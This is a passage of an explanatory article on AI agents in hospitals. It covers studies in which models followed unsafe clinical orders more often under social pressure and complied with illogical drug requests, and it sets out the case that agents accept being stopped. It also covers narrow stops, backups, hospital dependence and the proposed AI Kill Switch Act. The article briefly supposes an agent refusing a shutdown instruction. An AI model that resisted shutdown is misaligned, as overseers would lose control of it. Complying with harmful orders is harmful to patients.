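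Pressure from the person giving the order seems to matter. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia et al., 2026), apparently an earlier version of the same study, compared neutral requests with six kinds of social pressure, including appeals to authority. A later paper, *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, cites the group's finding that pressure raised the rate of harmful choices from 9.6% to 16%. An agent might therefore be most likely to follow a bad order when a senior doctor gives it in a hurry.

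The models' answers also varied between runs of the same case. The researchers ran cases ten times each, and all ten responses fell into the same category in 80.4% of these groups. Some of the other groups included both safe and potentially harmful choices, so a hospital that tests each case only once could miss the harmful ones.

The models in the study chose from prepared options and nobody acted on their answers, so it doesn't estimate how often agents would harm patients in a working hospital. A real doctor may also have a good reason to skip a test that a guideline recommends. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* describes a separate experiment in which five models overwhelmingly complied with illogical requests about drugs. For example, researchers told them that Tylenol had new side effects and asked for a note advising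 people to take acetaminophen, the same drug, instead.

Instructions can be wrong, so an agent should be able to question those that change a patient's care, but it should not be able to refuse an instruction to stop working. If a clinician tells it to stop ordering blood tests for a patient, for example, the agent should be able to question this, keep the tests in place and ask another clinician. An instruction to stop working only halts the software, and an agent that could refuse it might do so because of the same fault that made someone want to stop it.

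Stopping at the wrong moment can still hurt someone, so the agent or its control screen should show what the stop will interrupt. In the scan example, the message might read "Four blood tests are waiting to be sent, two for patients due tomorrow." Staff should hold the queued orders and read them before cancelling any, because the patients due tomorrow may still need their tests.

### Losing an agent is an outage

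Hospitals gradually come to depend on agents that work well. Intermountain's chief information and digital officer, Ryan Smith, told Becker's Hospital Review that its agents had become "tools that people rely on every day". He estimated that the one sorting help-desk tickets had saved 20,000 staff hours. If that figure covers the same five months as the 150,000 tickets, the agent saves about eight minutes per ticket, or roughly 130 hours a day. From the day it stopped, Intermountain would need about 17 people working eight-hour shifts to replace it. If a wider network failure had stopped the agent, those people would also face far more tickets than usual.

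A narrower stop does less damage. The doctor in the scan example could tell the agent to stop acting on one patient's case while it continued with the others. Any clinician treating the patient should be able to do this without permission. But if the agent is applying the wrong definition of "urgent", other patients may be waiting too long as well, so the narrow stop should also alert someone who can halt the whole agent.

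The backup could be an earlier version of the agent, a simpler program or staff using downtime procedures. An earlier version helps if an update caused the problem, but if the hospital gave the agent bad instructions, the earlier version would probably make the same mistakes. Staff are slower, but they are more likely to notice that a patient with suspected cancer can't wait three weeks.

Sometimes someone outside the hospital will decide to stop the agent. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* notes that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that rely on it, and asks whether the vendor or the customer's IT chief should decide. A US bill would also give the government a say.

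The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US Congress, would require large AI providers to be able to shut down their models, suspend particular users and cut off access. The sponsors' text covers companies that offer a model to others if they earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year and the computing power used to develop it cost more than $100 million. An ordinary hospital would have no duties under the bill, but its agents could stop working if the government ordered a provider to shut down the model they use.

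The bill takes some account of this. Regulators writing the detailed rules would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and whether to require providers to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. After an emergency order, the provider would have to notify users as soon as practicable, which could be after the shutdown. An appeal by the provider would not suspend the order.

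The bill is not law. Its sponsors introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, according to the U.S. Congress record. Two weeks later, one of them, the California Democrat Ted Lieu, said he wanted it to pass in 2026, according to his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). IT Brew reports that a Senate bill announced in September also proposes an "emergency button".

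Hospitals can prepare for a provider's shutdown without waiting for Congress, since a technical fault or security incident could have the same effect. They need to know which model each agent uses. If the agents that sort help-desk tickets, move appointments and follow up discharged patients all use the same model, they could all stop at once, and the hospital would need enough staff to cover all three jobs.
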